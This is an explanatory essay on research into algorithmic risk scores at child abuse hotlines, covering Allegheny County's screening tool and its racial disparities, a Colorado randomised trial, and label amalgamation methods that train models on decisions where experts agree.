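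A worker may be right to depart from even a correctly calculated score, because what the score predicts differs from what the county cares about (the construct gap). The investigators' decisions are a closer measure of what the county cares about, but they are selective labels because they exist only for investigated calls.

The study is therefore good evidence that workers' decisions did not simply follow the wrong scores, but weaker evidence that workers recognised the scores as wrong. The first point is enough to support the paper's main practical argument, that these decisions should not be fully automated, because an automated system would have acted on every faulty score.

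Interviews suggest that the workers' independence came partly from distrust. In a review of research on such tools, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) describes a 2022 study in which Anna Kawakami and colleagues observed and interviewed the county's call workers. The workers used details of the allegation to build a causal story about the family, which helped them decide when to overrule the score. But they did not know which data the tool used, and some felt pressure to follow it. Some reran it with slightly different data to see what changed the score. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) adds that the workers considered the tool unreliable and made a shared "game" of guessing how it worked.

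### Race and the dispute over the tool

Human discretion can make a tool's effects less fair. In Kentucky, judges who received risk scores for bail decisions overrode low and moderate scores more often for Black defendants than for white defendants, and racial gaps widened. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova found no similar pattern at the hotline. After the tool arrived, the investigation rate fell slightly for Black children and rose slightly for white children. Among calls with a high assessed score, the rate rose for both groups, slightly more for white children, and did not vary with neighbourhood poverty.

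Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*, asked what would have happened if the county had followed the tool without exception. Their figures cover calls that workers were free to dismiss, up to 2018:

| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
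| Workers, before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Workers, with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| The tool alone (simulated) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |

The simulated rule selects every child in the tool's high-risk category, 58% of the total, for investigation, so it selects more children of both races than the workers did. That alone could widen the racial gap in percentage points, but the relative gap is also larger. Black children's rate is 1.36 times white children's under the rule and 1.16 times under the workers' decisions. It is unclear whether the workers were also more accurate. In the original data, the tool alone was 4.5 points better than the workers at predicting the outcomes it was built to predict, but it was 2 points worse in the corrected data the county later supplied. Stapleton and colleagues withdrew any conclusion about accuracy.

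When the Associated Press reported the racial findings in April 2022, Erin Dalton, then director of the county's human services department, dismissed the simulation as "hypothetical" because the county would never use the tool on its own. She was right about how the county works, but the simulation is still relevant. The county defends the tool by saying that workers can overrule it, and the simulation estimates how much difference their decisions make.

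The county also argues that the tool has made screening fairer. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2023), in *Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, compared calls about Black and white children before and after the tool's introduction, using data up to 2020. They estimate that it reduced the racial gap in investigations by 19% overall, and by 46% among calls with the same score. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan built the tool, as the paper discloses. An earlier analysis by the developers, which the county gave to the Associated Press, found no statistically significant effect on the gap. The glitch study and Stapleton's simulation also show little change, but their data end in 2017 and 2018, so later changes may explain part of the disagreement. A smaller gap does not prove that children are better off, and Rittenhouse and colleagues say their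 study does not address this.

Other criticisms concern the model's design, which workers are less able to correct by being vigilant. In an example from the ACLU audit, a call concerns a five-year-old who scores 5, but the whole family is labelled high-risk because a 15-year-old sibling scores 18. In the auditors' data, 33% of households with a Black member would get that label, compared with 20% of other households. The model also used juvenile probation records, which are far more common in Black households. Removing them barely affected its ability to rank cases (the standard measure, on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, went from 0.739 to 0.737). Children scored up to 3 points higher if the alleged perpetrator in their case had used public behavioural health services, even when all their other data were identical. By January 2023 the US Justice Department was examining whether the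 tool could discriminate against families with disabilities, according to the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's *Allegheny County child welfare algorithm faces Justice Department scrutiny* (2023).

A worker can discover a missing history by opening the file. But if the model gives too much weight to a parent's old jail stay, the file will confirm the stay and the score will look correct. Families cannot challenge such a score either, because the county does not tell them their scores. Dalton said parents who knew their scores might avoid services they need.

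The county still uses the tool but has changed it, and no longer predicts new reports because people may report a family again for reasons other than serious abuse or neglect. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' current web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes the score as the likelihood that a child will experience "harm" within two years. The model predicts removal, so the construct gap remains.

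Workers also no longer see the numeric score for calls at either end of the scale. Under the rules the county described in 2024, a call with a score of 18 or more and a child under 16 gets a high-risk notice, and the software preselects an investigation. If the score is 12 or less and every child is at least seven, the worker gets a low-risk notice and the software preselects dismissal. Supervisors may override both and often do. Rittenhouse and colleagues describe an earlier, stricter low-risk rule and report that the notice initially covered only 4% of calls. A wrongly low score can therefore now lead the software to recommend dismissing the call, and the glitch study offers little evidence on how workers would respond.

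### Evidence from Colorado

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial of 4,681 cases in Larimer County, Colorado, that avoids some of the weaknesses of the Allegheny data. Teams of about five social workers discussed each report. For a random set of families, the teams could consult a tool modelled on Allegheny's, and they did so in at least 73% of those decisions. The researchers measured harm using hospital records, which exist whether or not anyone investigated the family.

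Children in the group with access to the tool had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. The teams shifted investigations towards children who were more likely to come to harm, without investigating more families overall or more of the families with high scores. Notes from the discussions suggest that, because the score summarised the family's past, the teams could give more attention to what it left out, such as a recent change in the household. The law did not allow a trial in which the algorithm decided alone, so Grimon and Mills used modelling to estimate how it would have done. They found that the teams with the tool would probably have done better than the algorithm alone.

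The Larimer trial supports De-Arteaga's view that people can add something to a useful score. It does not show that they can detect a bad one, because the researchers varied who could see the scores, not whether the scores were right. In Douglas County, caseworkers studied by Wildeman and colleagues rarely changed a decision to match the score. When they disagreed with it, they said the algorithm gave too much weight to the family's history and took no account of the context. The transcripts alone cannot show whether this was sound criticism or a way to justify a decision already made.

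Grimon and Mills acknowledge that in other fields, people who overrule algorithms often make decisions worse. They think the Larimer teams did better partly because they had information the algorithm lacked and understood what went into the score. Allegheny's workers also had information the algorithm lacked but, judging from the 2022 interviews, did not understand what went into the score.

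## Learning from cases on which experts agree

The hotline workers' past decisions contain information about families that is missing from the recorded outcomes. De-Arteaga proposes training models on those decisions, but only in cases where different experts would nearly always make the same decision. In 2018 she and her colleagues applied the idea only to dismissed calls, and their 2021 paper extended it to investigated calls.

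### Adding the calls that workers dismiss

A model that learns to predict removals from investigated calls has few or no examples of the calls that workers nearly always dismiss. De-Arteaga and colleagues put those calls back into the training data in 2018, with the workers' decision as the label. They first train a model to predict the decision itself, which is possible because workers decide on every call. If that model gives a call less than a small chance ε of investigation, the call joins the training set:

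training set = {(x, y) : D = 1} ∪ {(x, d) : P(D = 1 | x) < ε}.

The label d is nearly always 0 for these extra calls, so the method treats a confident dismissal as proof that no removal would have followed. With these calls added, every kind of call is represented, and reweighting can correct the remaining imbalance as long as workers do not respond to information outside the record. If they do, and so decide similar-looking calls differently, those calls are not predictable enough to be added, and the method leaves that problem unchanged.

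The researchers tried this on their hotline data, using the first referral for each of 47,305 children and a threshold of ε = 0.05. They compared three models: one trained only on investigated calls, one trained on the enlarged set, and one that also used reweighting. On the real data, all three performed the same overall. Many of the workers' decisions to investigate were highly predictable, but few of their dismissals were, so the method had added very little.

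The improvement appeared in the altered version of the data, in which the researchers turned all but the most predictable investigations into correct dismissals. On this data, the model trained only on investigated calls did very badly at picking out a small number of high-risk calls, and the enlarged training set fixed this. Testing on investigated calls alone did not reveal the failure. But because the researchers made the dismissals correct by design, the experiment shows that the method works if the experts are right. It does not test that assumption, which is the one that most needs support.

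### Finding agreement when one person decides each case

The 2021 method uses confident decisions both to investigate and not to investigate. If nearly every worker would investigate a certain kind of call, the call gets the label 1 even when no removal followed, so a family that needed a visit and then recovered no longer counts as a false alarm. The method targets the construct gap more than missing outcomes.

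Only one worker decides each call at the hotline, so agreement cannot be measured by comparing several experts' decisions on the same case. A designer also cannot assume that child welfare staff generally agree. In *Unwanted variability in child welfare decision making*, 49 professionals rated the quality of care in ten written cases, and their reliability was 0.50 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. About a quarter of the variation came from some raters being systematically stricter than others. In *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cheng and Chouldechova found that senior workers at a child abuse hotline were far more likely than junior ones to send a call for investigation. The method can still work despite such disagreement because it needs experts to agree on only some cases, but it must identify which ones.

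De-Arteaga and colleagues again begin with a model of the decisions, P(D = 1 | x), and keep the cases where its prediction is close to 0 or 1. Such a prediction is not enough to show that experts agree. Suppose one worker takes all the calls about truancy and investigates every one. The model will predict investigation of those calls with near certainty, although it has only learned one person's habit.

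The next step is to find out whose past decisions a prediction depends on. One could retrain the model many times, giving a different worker's decisions slightly more weight each time, and see how far the prediction moves. Influence functions, a tool from robust statistics, estimate the same thing without retraining. Let the decisions of expert h count 1 + ε times in training, where ε is now a tiny extra weight, and let θ be the fitted parameters of the model. The influence of h on the prediction for a case x is

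I(h, x) = dP(D = 1 | x, θ) / dε at ε = 0,

which the chain rule turns into

I(h, x) = −∇P(D = 1 | x, θ)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · Σ ∇L(xⱼ, dⱼ).

The sum runs over the cases that h decided, and L is the model's prediction error on each. The gradient of L gives the direction in which those cases pull the parameters. H, the matrix of second derivatives of the total error, determines how far the parameters move in response, and the first term converts that movement into a change in the prediction for x.

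In the truancy example, the one worker's influence would be large and everyone else's small, so the method would drop those calls from the set. It keeps the near-certain predictions that do not depend on one or a few people. Call that set A. Label amalgamation then trains the final model on

Y_A = D if the case is in A, and Y otherwise.

A hybrid variant keeps separate models and chooses between their predictions according to whether a new case resembles those in A. A deferral variant leaves such cases to the experts and makes predictions only for the rest. Deferral avoids teaching a model what the experts already know, but the model then cannot catch a worker who, through haste or inexperience, decides differently than colleagues would.

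### When the combined label is better

To see what the method depends on, suppose that 1,000 cases have recorded outcomes, experts agree on 300 of them, and we know the truth about every case. A label is wrong when it differs from the construct of interest, Yc.

| Label used for training | Wrong among the 300 agreed cases | Wrong among the other 700 | Total wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed outcome | 45 | 70 | 115 |
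| Expert decision | 15 | 140 | 155 |
| Amalgamated label | 15 | 70 | 85 |

The amalgamated label is more accurate than the observed outcome if the experts' decisions have fewer errors than the outcome within A. It is more accurate than the experts' decisions if the outcome has fewer errors than they do outside A. The experts can therefore improve the labels even when they are less accurate than the outcome overall, as they are here. But if they were wrong about 60 of the 300 agreed cases, the amalgamated label would have 130 errors, and the designer would do better to ignore the experts.

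The total number of errors is only a rough guide, because their pattern matters too. A model can average out 45 random errors, but it will learn 15 errors that all concern the same kind of family. Errors on which experts agree are likely to be systematic in this way, since the method selects cases where the decision follows predictably from the record.

### Results in simulation and at the hotline

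Nobody knows the true construct in real data, but researchers can define it in a simulation. De-Arteaga and colleagues tested the method in a simulated clinical setting and on real child welfare records. In the version published in *Management Science* in 2025, five years after the dissertation, they report that amalgamation predicted better than training on either outcomes or expert decisions alone. The dissertation's own results may differ.

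The 2021 paper reports that amalgamation found more of the high-risk cases that worried the hotline's experts but were not fully captured by the outcome the county's model predicts. This is more encouraging than the 2018 result, plausibly because the method changed. The earlier version could use only confident dismissals, which were rare at the hotline, while the later one can also use confident decisions to investigate, which were much more common. Still, the real-data evidence is weaker than the simulations on the most important point, because the researchers did not have the true construct and could compare models only against other imperfect records.

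### When agreement is shared error

The main objection to the method is that experts may agree because they share a mistake. They may have had the same training, work under the same rules, or hold the same prejudice. The method's safeguards cannot detect this. Suppose every expert rated women's cases as less urgent than identical men's cases. This uniform bias would make decisions easy to predict, so the biased cases would pass the first step. The cases would also pass the influence step, because no single expert would be responsible for the bias. If only some experts were biased, however, decisions about women would depend on who made them, which would be a reason for the method to exclude those cases.

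A demographic parity check, which compares how often different groups receive the same decision within the agreed cases, is a partial safeguard. If experts consistently give urgent care to 30% of men and 5% of women, a designer should want to know why before training on those decisions. The check cannot establish whether the difference is bias, because the groups may differ in what they need. Equal rates can also hide bias. Suppose 20 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women need urgent care, and experts give it to all 20 of those men but only 20 of those women. The rates are equal, but 20 women who need urgent care don't get it. To tell bias from a real difference in need, a designer would have to know Yc, and the method is used because Yc is not in the data.

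De-Arteaga and colleagues had anticipated the objection in 2018. They answered that treating consistency as a sign of correctness is often reasonable when the decision-makers are knowledgeable experts. When it is not, they added, a designer can still use the method to compare the model of decisions with the model of outcomes on the cases that experts confidently dismiss. If the two models disagree on those cases, at least one is wrong, and the designer knows where to investigate before deploying anything.

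The method is therefore conditional, and someone has to judge each setting using information that is not in the data. That seems a fair answer as far as it goes. Refusing to learn from experts would not give a designer neutral labels either, since a child's removal also results from officials' decisions. But the judgment gets harder once a tool is in use. The referrals in the 2018 study predate Allegheny's screening tool. If workers later agree about a kind of call, they may do so because they all saw the same score, and a model trained on their agreement would partly be learning from the earlier tool's output.

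The harm from a shared error also depends on whether anyone can discover it. A family that the hotline wrongly dismisses may be reported again, which could expose the mistake. But if doctors agree that a certain kind of coma patient will never wake, and always withdraw life support, no such patient will survive to show that they were wrong. Schoeffer and colleagues tried ten sources of labels for coma patients, including expert agreement, and tests on known outcomes could not show that expert agreement was the right one. De-Arteaga co-wrote that study, and its advice to predict something else instead strongly suggests a limit to her own earlier method.

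In a separate line of work, *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) develops a test that can show when an algorithm fails to predict its intended construct. The test is based on the idea from psychometrics that a measure of one thing should not turn out to measure something else. An amalgamated score would be a natural candidate for the test because its target mixes two labels. As with any falsification test, passing it would not prove that the score is valid.

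### Keeping the uncertainty

Amalgamation turns an expert judgment into a definite label. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, August 2026) instead keeps it as a probability. Its data cover 2,497 cardiac arrest patients. For 1,429 of them, nobody could observe whether they would have recovered, because treatment was withdrawn or another terminal event such as organ failure occurred. Three to five experts independently reviewed each of these patients and estimated the chance of recovery under continued treatment, on a seven-step scale from no chance to more likely than not.

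The team trained a neural network on patients whose outcomes were known and patients whose outcomes were not. One setting controlled how closely the network followed the experts' estimates, and another controlled how much weight it gave to patients with known poor outcomes. The team then evaluated the network on each group separately, measuring accuracy for patients with known outcomes and agreement with the experts for the rest. Following the experts more closely generally made predictions worse for patients with known outcomes. Models that ranked those patients about equally well could also give quite different probabilities to patients with unknown outcomes.

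This trade-off complicates the case for amalgamation, which aims to improve on both sources at once, but does not refute it, because the two methods use expert judgment differently and agreement with experts is not the same as accuracy. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that agreement is not accuracy and treat their estimates as evidence of what experts believe. A practical drawback of their approach is that it needs several specialists to review each past case, while De-Arteaga's amalgamation works with decisions that an organisation has already recorded.

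Statisticians have another option, which is to report what the data leave open. For a given kind of call, the probability of removal cannot be lower than it would be if no dismissed call would have led to one, or higher than if all of them would have:

P(Y=1 | x, D=1) · P(D=1 | x) ≤ P(Y=1 | x) ≤ P(Y=1 | x, D=1) · P(D=1 | x) + P(D=0 | x).

If workers investigate 4% of such calls and half of those lead to removal, the probability lies between 2% and 98%. Label amalgamation in effect relies on the experts' judgment to choose the bottom of that range. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) uses more refined reasoning of this kind to study which combinations of fairness and accuracy an algorithm could achieve. When the decision-maker may have seen information outside the record, it obtains only a range of answers for certain measures of error. It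 obtains a single answer by assuming that the record explains which outcomes are missing and that every kind of case has a real chance of being observed. The last assumption fails for the cases on which experts agree, so for those cases one must either accept a very wide range or trust the experts.

### Finding someone who would disagree

Influence functions can also locate disagreement. *Doubting AI Predictions* (De-Arteaga, Chouldechova and Dubrawski, 2022) uses them to suggest whom a doctor should ask for a second opinion on a model's recommendation. The model has learned from the judgments of several experts and combines them into a single recommendation, either 0 or 1. The method picks the expert whose past decisions push the prediction hardest towards the other value. If no expert's decisions push it that way, the method can't suggest anyone.

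The researchers tested the influence method on 98 sets of images from colposcopies, which are examinations of the cervix. Six physicians had each rated the quality of every set, and they disagreed on 66% of them. For those cases, the method named a physician who disagreed with the model 72% of the time. A simpler approach, which modeled each physician separately, did so 64% of the time. The gap was wider when the model had given the less common answer, 69% against 50%. The influence method also spread requests more evenly across the six physicians, which could keep any one of them from being overloaded with doubtful cases.

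The two approaches differ overall by roughly five of about 65 disputed cases, which is too few to conclude much. The study also did not test whether a second opinion leads to better decisions. In an experiment reported in *Does More Advice Help?* (2024), people who could ask for second opinions followed a model's wrong advice less often and did not become more likely to reject its good advice. However, the second opinions mostly agreed with the model, and *Does More Advice Help?* suggests that this may have protected people from being talked out of correct answers. De-Arteaga's method deliberately looks for the person most likely to object, even when the model is right, so it could lose that protection.
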